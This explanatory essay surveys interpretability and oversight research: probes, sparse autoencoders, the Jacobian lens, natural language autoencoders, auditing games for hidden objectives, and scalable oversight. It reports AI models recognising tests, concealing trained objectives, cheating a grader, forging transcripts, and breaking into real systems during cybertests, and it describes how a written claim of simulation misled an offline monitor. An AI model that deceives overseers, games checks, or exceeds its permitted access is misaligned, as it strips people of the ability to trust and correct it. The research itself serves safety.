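Researchers first trained a relative of the SAE to imitate the model's MLP layers, using 30 million features. For each prompt, they held the attention patterns fixed and added back the imitation's errors, so that its output exactly matched the real model's. Under these conditions, one feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. An attribution graph shows each active feature as a point and each effect as an arrow. Software removes the weak arrows, and people group and label what remains.

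The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. The researchers had expected to show that the model didn't plan ahead and wrote one word at a time until it needed a rhyme.

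To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. The change affected the words leading up to the ending as well as the ending itself, which is good evidence that the features play a role in the writing.

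Researchers asked a model to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total as roughly 92. Another computed only the last digit, 5, using a feature that responded when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. If the estimate is right to within five, 95 is the only possible total that ends in 5. The researchers tested the second path by replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", and the answer then ended in 8.

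The same feature was active in less obvious places, such as when the model worked out the publication year of a numbered journal volume. But when somebody asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing, while its actual method developed because it had to get sums right.

These are two of the method's successes, but the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to work through. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one token and ignores another, because the method holds attention fixed. Each graph shows how an imitation of the model works, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model until someone tests it with an intervention.

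### The Jacobian lens and the "global workspace"

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way of reading a model's intermediate steps that takes less compute. Gurnee and colleagues started with the words a model can produce and looked for the internal patterns that make it more likely to say each one, either immediately or later on. They didn't try to discover every concept the model represents.

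Take a token's residual stream h at some middle layer. A small change to any number in h will change the numbers in the last layer, for that token and for later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. It says how much each number in the last layer would change for a small change in each number in h. Gurnee and colleagues computed the table at many positions in 1,000 texts and took the average, J. They then read h as follows:

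lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Multiplying h by J estimates what the remaining layers would do with h, on average. The rest of the formula is how the model normally turns its last layer's output into words: norm rescales the numbers, W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then reads the most probable words.

Averaging is essential because the Jacobian for a single text would mix the model's general readiness to produce a word with computation specific to that text. An older method, the logit lens, omits the Jacobian and applies the last step directly to the middle layers. This often produces nonsense in earlier layers, where the model represents information differently.

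When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. While it did so, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other tests, the lens picked up a bug in code the model was reading and the function of a protein from its raw sequence.

The researchers compare these representations to the global workspace theory of the human brain, which holds that many specialized processes run in parallel outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. People can report what is in the workspace, deliberately hold it in mind, reason with it and use it for new tasks, but the workspace contains only a small part of the brain's activity.

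The lens finds representations that a model is ready to put into words, so the model can report them, as expected. It is more interesting that they also have the other properties. Only a few of the lens's word patterns are strongly active at any moment, and the J-space is the team's name for the activations that can be built from a few such patterns. When the team suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

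Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a more precise test using a Spanish text. An intervention disrupted the model's ability to report that the text was in Spanish or reason with that fact, but left its automatic processing of the language intact. The model seems to have at least two routes for using the same fact, and only one runs through the J-space.

The theory also predicts that if a model reasons using representations of things it might say, training it on what it would say if asked should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" also appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. This result would be hard to explain if the J-space only recorded what the model was about to say.

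The analogy with the brain's global workspace is imperfect. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the human workspace. But the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, and a language model has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues also couldn't tell whether anything in the model matches the sudden "ignition" with which information is thought to enter the human workspace. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

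The lens finds only concepts that fit in one token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to particular positions in the text that distort the average. They sorted activations into groups, computed a separate Jacobian for each and learned how much weight to give each group, which mostly meant discarding the bad ones. In their tests, the new version more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Even a perfect version would miss most of what the model represents, because most of it lies outside the J-space.

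### Are neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, worked with Olah on the early studies of image networks and started the OpenAI project that had GPT-4 explain neurons. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. He thinks that researchers can study neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them.

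Much of the original evidence came from InceptionV1, the image network in which Olah had found his car detector. One of its neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In 2019 he and Olah also found a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across dog neurons for later layers to recover. When Cammarata looked again, no later layer recovered it, and he knows of no other published example.

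He also retrained the network with design improvements that engineers have adopted since the original, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds. If networks packed unrelated things together when they ran out of room, the smaller versions should have had more muddled neurons instead.

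Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion in language models to neurons that began with one meaning and expanded to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the things it detects were unrelated.

His main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. He warns that the exact figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what qualifies as one job.

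In the two-neuron example, one neuron goes up for tax law and down for Canada, and the other goes up for cats and down for both of the others. Both neurons respond to more than one topic, but three of their four poles respond to only one, even though the network uses superposition by design. A high share of such poles makes labeling easier, but it doesn't by itself rule out superposition. Cammarata's experiments with different sizes are better evidence of whether a network uses superposition, though they used an image network.

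In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, but accepted that some are truly polysemantic.

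AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used a description to decide whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation of the neuron, based on its description, took the place of the real one where it was strongly active. It made up for 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
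- Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

I find the second test the most informative of the three, because a description that only named the right topic would probably fail it. The first is easier because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a judge could do well on a Colorado neuron knowing only its topic.

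Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" both times. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

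The John neuron has one function or two, depending on whether one looks at its input or its output. Part of the dispute is about definitions, such as what counts as a single function, but critics have also questioned the measurements.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the sparsity result holds in other models. The authors took 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models could get by with a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, single-block models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

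They also re-examined Goodfire's model. Goodfire had left untouched the one expert that the model uses for every token. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% in Goodfire's figure. With a more efficient way of choosing which neurons to keep, keeping 12% was enough. A loss increase of 2.9% may not be trivial either, if Bushnaq is right about how much training a small increase can undo.

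testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. Safety researchers most want explanations for unusual situations, so it matters which texts Goodfire used. The post suggests trying gibberish, attempts to trick the model, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

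Chris Potts of Stanford was harsher, calling Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

I think neurons in current models are much more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. The case against superposition is weaker. The old and new figures come from different models and tools, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to each.

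### How much of a large model can anyone explain?

Cammarata's figures suggest that researchers understand nearly all of the neurons in a large model. In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that they understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Both could be roughly right, because researchers could label every neuron and still be far from explaining what the model does.

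A label describes when a neuron fires, but explaining an answer also requires describing how the neurons worked together to produce it. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for one token, and an answer might run to hundreds of tokens. Even if every label were perfect, reading the labels for one token at one per second would take more than three days. AI agents can read much faster, but someone still has to turn the result into an account that a person can follow and check.

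In 2025, Amodei gave mortgage lending as an example of where explaining a model's output would be useful. Some laws require lenders to explain their decisions, which rules out models that nobody can see inside. To comply, a lender would have to show how an applicant's details led to a refusal. Researchers have come closest to this kind of explanation with attribution graphs, which gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of short prompts.

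## What has interpretability done for safety so far?

A person checking a model for deception needs to learn something true that she couldn't have learned more easily by reading what the model wrote. She doesn't need the full explanation that a lender would owe a rejected applicant. By that standard, the simplest interpretability tool has one of the best records, and researchers have struggled to match it with some better-known tools.

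### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, a researcher gathers texts in which a model deceives someone and texts in which it is honest. She runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer, and fits the formula

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting w and b until the scores match her labels as closely as possible. The language model doesn't change, and once she has the activations, she can usually do the fitting on an ordinary laptop.

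Running a probe takes very little computation. If h has 5,000 numbers, checking a token takes about 5,000 multiplications. A model with 30 billion weights needs roughly 30 billion to produce that token, or six million times as many. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the transcript. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) found that probes were about as accurate as medium-sized language models at this kind of monitoring and used about a millionth of the computing power.

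A probe can also work before the model has written any output. Anthropic researchers had trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if it gave 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a probe for these models without using any examples of the bad behavior. They took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, recorded the activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference as w. Given one prompt that would trigger the bad behavior and one that wouldn't, the probe scored the dangerous prompt higher more than 99% of the time. But behavior that people train into a model on purpose may be easier to detect than behavior that develops by itself.

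*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested a probe on less artificial cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. When the researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it flagged 95–99% of the deceptive answers. They still considered this too weak to be a robust defense, and an example helps explain why. If a model gave a million answers and 100 were deceptive, the probe would flag at least 95 of those and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. A probe this good is a useful first filter, but a more discerning person or system has to check what it flags.

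More recent probes target reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies the behavior and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has an interest in the result, but an inexpensive check would be very useful here because developers train models on enormous numbers of automatically graded tasks and cannot pay for a careful review of each one.

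The main weakness of probes is that they learn whatever separates the two labeled sets of examples. If most of the deceptive texts happen to be about business, the probe may detect business instead of deception, and the researcher won't notice until she tests it on other kinds of text.

### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed likely to help with this weakness. An SAE learns its features without labels, so a feature for harmful requests shouldn't depend on the quirks of one small dataset. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this idea in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training.

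An ordinary probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A classifier that used the single best SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

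The team then trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The reconstruction had apparently lost some relevant information, which fits the performance losses that Bushnaq and Gao described.

The result held across other tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, including ones with few examples or unreliable labels, where SAEs might have been expected to do well, and found that SAEs had no consistent advantage. DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority, and by December 2025 it had changed its whole approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering toward directly solving problems that matter for safety and measuring progress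 empirically.

These tests favored probes in that the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labeled examples of it. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model has neither that knowledge nor the examples. SAEs might be more useful to her because they can reveal things she hadn't thought to look for.

### The search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it.

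*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to do things it believed a reward model would score highly. Developers first trained it on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing why. To win the auditing game, an auditor had to discover this underlying motive, not just a symptom such as the chocolate.

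Four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective, and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The three successful teams had two advantages over the fourth. They could look inside the model and they could search for the fictional paper, so their success may not be due to interpretability alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in the earlier work "crucially relied on training data access". They cite a later study in which Bricken and colleagues gave AI agents the same task. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the data that produced the hidden objective, but failed with one trained on text that left out the fictional documents.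 An SAE of the first kind may have worked largely as a way to search for incriminating documents.

That still has some value, because a developer auditing her own model has the training data but far too much of it to read. But the harmful documents might be extremely rare, or there might be none if the model learned its objective from many harmless ones. An auditor would then have to identify the objective from the model itself.

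### Steering a model away from suspicion

Auditors often ask more specifically whether a model is behaving well only because it has noticed the test. This question became pressing with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found Sonnet 4.5 far better than earlier models at recognizing tests. In about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, according to its system card, the safety report Anthropic publishes with each release.

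Anthropic's researchers responded by trying to remove the suspicion. The method is called steering. They compare a model's activations on texts that look like tests with its activations on similar texts that don't, and take the difference as a direction v. While the model works, they then replace its activations h with

h + αv

A positive α strengthens the model's representation that it is being tested, and a negative α weakens it. If the model's good behavior depends on this representation, a negative α should make it behave worse.

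When Anthropic researchers interfered with a model's ability to recognize tests, it behaved worse in some of them, though Anthropic judged that the steered model still compared reasonably well with earlier Claude models. *Neurons for Desperation*, which recounts a talk by an interpretability researcher on the team, reports that the model "started doing more bad stuff". Reading transcripts could not have shown this, because researchers had to change what the model represented while keeping the test the same.

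Suppressing these representations made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse, but not necessarily because it stopped suspecting that it was being watched. Some of the representations concerned fake or suspicious content in general, so suppressing them may have made the model less careful about things like scams. Pushing activations hard in any direction can also disrupt a model, so researchers compare the effect with that of random directions.

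Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that researchers working on Claude Opus 4.6 derived steering vectors from the difference between a prompt saying the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't. They added these vectors at every layer, at about a tenth of the size of a typical activation, which was weak enough to keep the model coherent. In six of the nine alignment tests they examined, the model showed almost no sign of test awareness even before steering. In the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced the model's suspicion that it was being tested, both in what it wrote and in its activations when researchers translated them into English.

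### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic introduced the translation tool, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026. There are no known correct descriptions of activations to compare its output with, so the developers judged each description by whether another model could use it to rebuild the activation.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description. It never sees the text that the original model was reading. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a list of activations. Training repeats the following steps:

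1. Run the original model on some text and take its activation h at one layer.
2. Have the verbalizer write a description z, or several alternatives.
3. Have the reconstructor turn z back into an activation ĥ.
4. Reward the verbalizer according to how close ĥ is to h, and adjust the reconstructor to bring it closer.

Leaving aside some refinements, the reward is

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). A description that leads the reconstructor to produce (0.8, 0.6) gets a reward of −0.08, while one that leads it to produce (0, 1) gets −0.40. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. This is the same kind of reinforcement learning that developers use to train chatbots, with the reconstructor in place of the human rater.

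Two untrained copies produced nonsense, so the team first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary text. After this training, the NLA's reconstructions had 30–40% less squared error than a baseline that always guesses the average activation. Reinforcement learning then increased that reduction to 60–80%.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the English is readable or truthful, so the two copies could in principle invent a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The team tested the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

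### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used NLAs while deciding whether to release Opus 4.6. The clearest success involved a bug that made early versions of the model sometimes answer English questions in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to have triggered the switch, because the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne.

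The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. Researchers saw the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language, and suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They then found such examples in the data. An auditor might have found them without the NLA, but would first have needed a reason to search the data for them.

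In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. They also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph confirmed that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

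The audit also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test without writing that down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as test-aware if the NLA description of any of them clearly referred to a test. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware by this measure, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote down a suspicion. Anthropic reported a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems.

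For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using the model for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. To check that the measure moved in the right direction, the team asked Claude to rewrite the prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some differences were too small to mean much.

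The team recommends using these percentages only to compare one test with another, not as estimates of how often the model believed it was being tested. Sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would have raised the percentages. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly wrote it, because the written remark took up only a small part of a long response.

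An easier method would be to ask the model afterward whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but a model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues it missed the first time, and a deceptive model might lie. They don't report a direct comparison of the two methods, which would have been useful.

### The auditing game again

The team also returned to the hidden objective, this time with AI agents as auditors. Each agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could question a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had the secret preferences. Some agents also got an NLA, an SAE or the training data. Neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained directly on the fictional documents.

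Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA and no training data found the hidden objective 12–15% of the time. Agents without an NLA found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found a description of the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

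This is a real improvement on the 2025 game, where success depended heavily on the training data, but a success rate of about one in seven is still low. If the runs were independent, an auditor who ran the agent 20 times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one correct report. She would also get about 17 wrong ones, and in a real audit she would have no obvious way to tell which reports were correct.

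Some details make the result look more fragile. NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model described the model's separate habits but not the objective behind them, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to pick. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules gave too little. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The change seems reasonable, but it favors tools like NLAs.

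Searching the right data remained a very strong alternative. When agents had only the early training data, which contained the fictional documents, they usually found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and an NLA gave them no benefit.

### When a fluent explanation is false

An NLA's description of a model's activations is a guess, just like the label a person gives an SAE feature after reading a list of example texts. People labeling features know they are guessing, but it is easy to forget that an NLA is too, because its description is already in finished prose. When the team retested the rabbit couplet from the attribution-graph research on Opus 4.6, the NLA referred to phrases, such as "Wearing my white jacket", that appeared nowhere in the text.

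Invented quotations are easy to catch because researchers can check them against the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to learn when the descriptions are reliable. Statements about the general theme of a text were right more often than statements about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training may not fix the problem.

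Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check, and they are the ones that auditors care about. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't encode. Its initial training may encourage this, because it learned from summaries by a Claude model that the team had asked to imagine what another language model must be "thinking about". The team admits that this introduces unknown biases.

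One way to test an NLA's description is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but included a formula rewarding even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so the description must have captured something about the reward that the model was using. But the original behavior was brittle, and the team apparently could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

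A similar test would be valuable for the training task on which Claude Mythos Preview cheated. The model used a macro that its instructions forbade, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true, which the NLA described as a trick to mislead the grader. A human might well have reached the same conclusion from the script alone. The NLA added evidence about the model's reasoning, but a verbalizer that was merely good at guessing motives could have written much the same description.

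Compute also limits how widely people can use NLAs. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Researchers have to choose which parts of the transcript to read, and they could easily miss a brief thought about avoiding detection.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a question about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated. This is more convenient when a researcher knows what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer. In the team's tests, simple rewording changed scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about making brand names easy to remember. An NLA receives no question that could suggest an answer, which is one reason the mention of Russian was fairly convincing.

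### Plain neurons as tools

NLAs need two extra language models, and probes need labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tried to avoid both requirements by using the neurons that models already have.

Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed direction, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Its activation rises when certain things appear in the text, so the neuron can serve as a detector, and its direction as a ready-made steering vector. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked suitable neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatically generated descriptions of the neurons, and the words that the Jacobian lens associated with their directions.

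These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A developer who already has labels should therefore still train a probe. The neurons look more useful when a problem is new and nobody has collected examples yet. They steered behavior about as well as trained methods did.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a model before and after additional training. This helped an auditor find behaviors that the training had hidden, including backdoors, which are responses to a secret trigger. They then studied models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so someone may be able to recover it. A developer who only checks that the model now answers questions about cyberattacks incorrectly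 could therefore release a model that is more dangerous than she thinks.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, investigators began to study incidents that no researcher had planted. During cybersecurity tests by an outside partner, several Claude models broke into real systems. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the partner's setup had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

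In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation, which they had repeatedly written. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that account and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. It now attributes the Mythos 5 case to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

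Most of the support for the new account came from black-box experiments. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real.

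Interpretability played a smaller part. Anthropic said its interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" that what the model wrote was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or sounded more confident than that state indicated. This agrees with the other evidence but would not have been enough on its own to overturn the July account. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 was more definite about the model's reckless actions in general. In those cases, interpretability indicated that the model was aware that it was breaking the rules at the time.

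Anthropic investigated a separate set of tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organizations. Lindsey lists both investigations among those his interpretability team has worked on. He argues that such cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is the kind of question his team studies.

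In July, in OpenAI's largest incident of the year, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at the company broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to fake or delete such transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of those it evaluated contained small successful forgeries.

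Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI said it was no longer available. Henry argues that people should not call such a model unreadable when nobody had tried to read it. That seems fair, although existing tools might not have helped much. He also quotes a warning from DeepMind's team that most interpretability methods struggle with large models that act over long periods. OpenAI said that its usual system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for this test.

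### Monitors in production

Anthropic's inquiry also gave a practical reason to want monitors that don't rely on a model's written reasoning. The company tested several monitors on transcripts of its own incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably. Its offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model had written that everything was simulated and the monitor treated that claim as true. A probe that looks for signs of reckless action in the activations might be less easily misled by such a claim, though it could make other mistakes.

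In May 2026, Anthropic considered NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring. By December, according to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. His team had also shifted from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks toward research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey does not yet consider the new monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

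## How is scalable oversight supposed to work?

Researchers in scalable oversight want AI to help a developer judge whether a 40,000-line program written by a model is any good. A monitor that reads the model's activations may detect cheating, but it can't measure the quality of the program. Scalable oversight methods look quite different, but they all depend on the premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it.

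### Is checking easier than doing?

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that AI systems keep taking on harder tasks, while people's ability to evaluate hard tasks reliably barely improves. He expected training on human feedback to start failing once the tasks become too hard for people to evaluate. AI assistance could delay that failure, but only if people can use the help, as a code reviewer can when an assistant points her to a suspicious line.

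Leike thinks the premise holds in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and people choose between smartphones they couldn't build. Computer scientists have a more precise version of the idea. They call the class of problems a computer can solve quickly P, and the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly NP. A sudoku can take a person all evening to solve, but the solution takes only a minute or two to check. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

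The premise that checking work is easier than doing it has exceptions in cryptography. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. These cases matter because in each, somebody wants the checking to be hard. A model that hid a security hole in a program would be in much the same position as the person encrypting the message. The premise also looks doubtful where results are slow to appear and people disagree about what went right. Leike gave economic policy as an example, and said he didn't know whether anyone has a reliable way to tell which policies are good.

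He cares most about alignment research, because he wants AI systems to do it. He claims that research in general is easier to evaluate than to generate. A researcher who could never have thought of a proposal can often see that an objection to it is correct. If AI critics raise the objections and she only has to confirm them, she can filter out every proposal with a flaw she would recognize once somebody pointed it out.

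That still leaves the flaws she wouldn't recognize. Leike told Filan that alignment is "still so vague and confusing" and that experts disagree a lot about the most promising directions. If they can't agree about each other's proposals, they may not be much better at judging an AI's. Some flaws in a plan for controlling a superintelligence might not show until one exists. The premise seems safest for the parts of alignment research that resemble other machine learning work, such as running an experiment and reading the results, and weakest for deciding which experiments are worth running.

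### Critique models

The simplest way to use the premise is to train a model to find flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries meant to cover one aspect of a text. People wrote example summaries and critiques, and marked whether each summary had a flaw and whether each critique was valid. The researchers then trained a single model to do all of these tasks.

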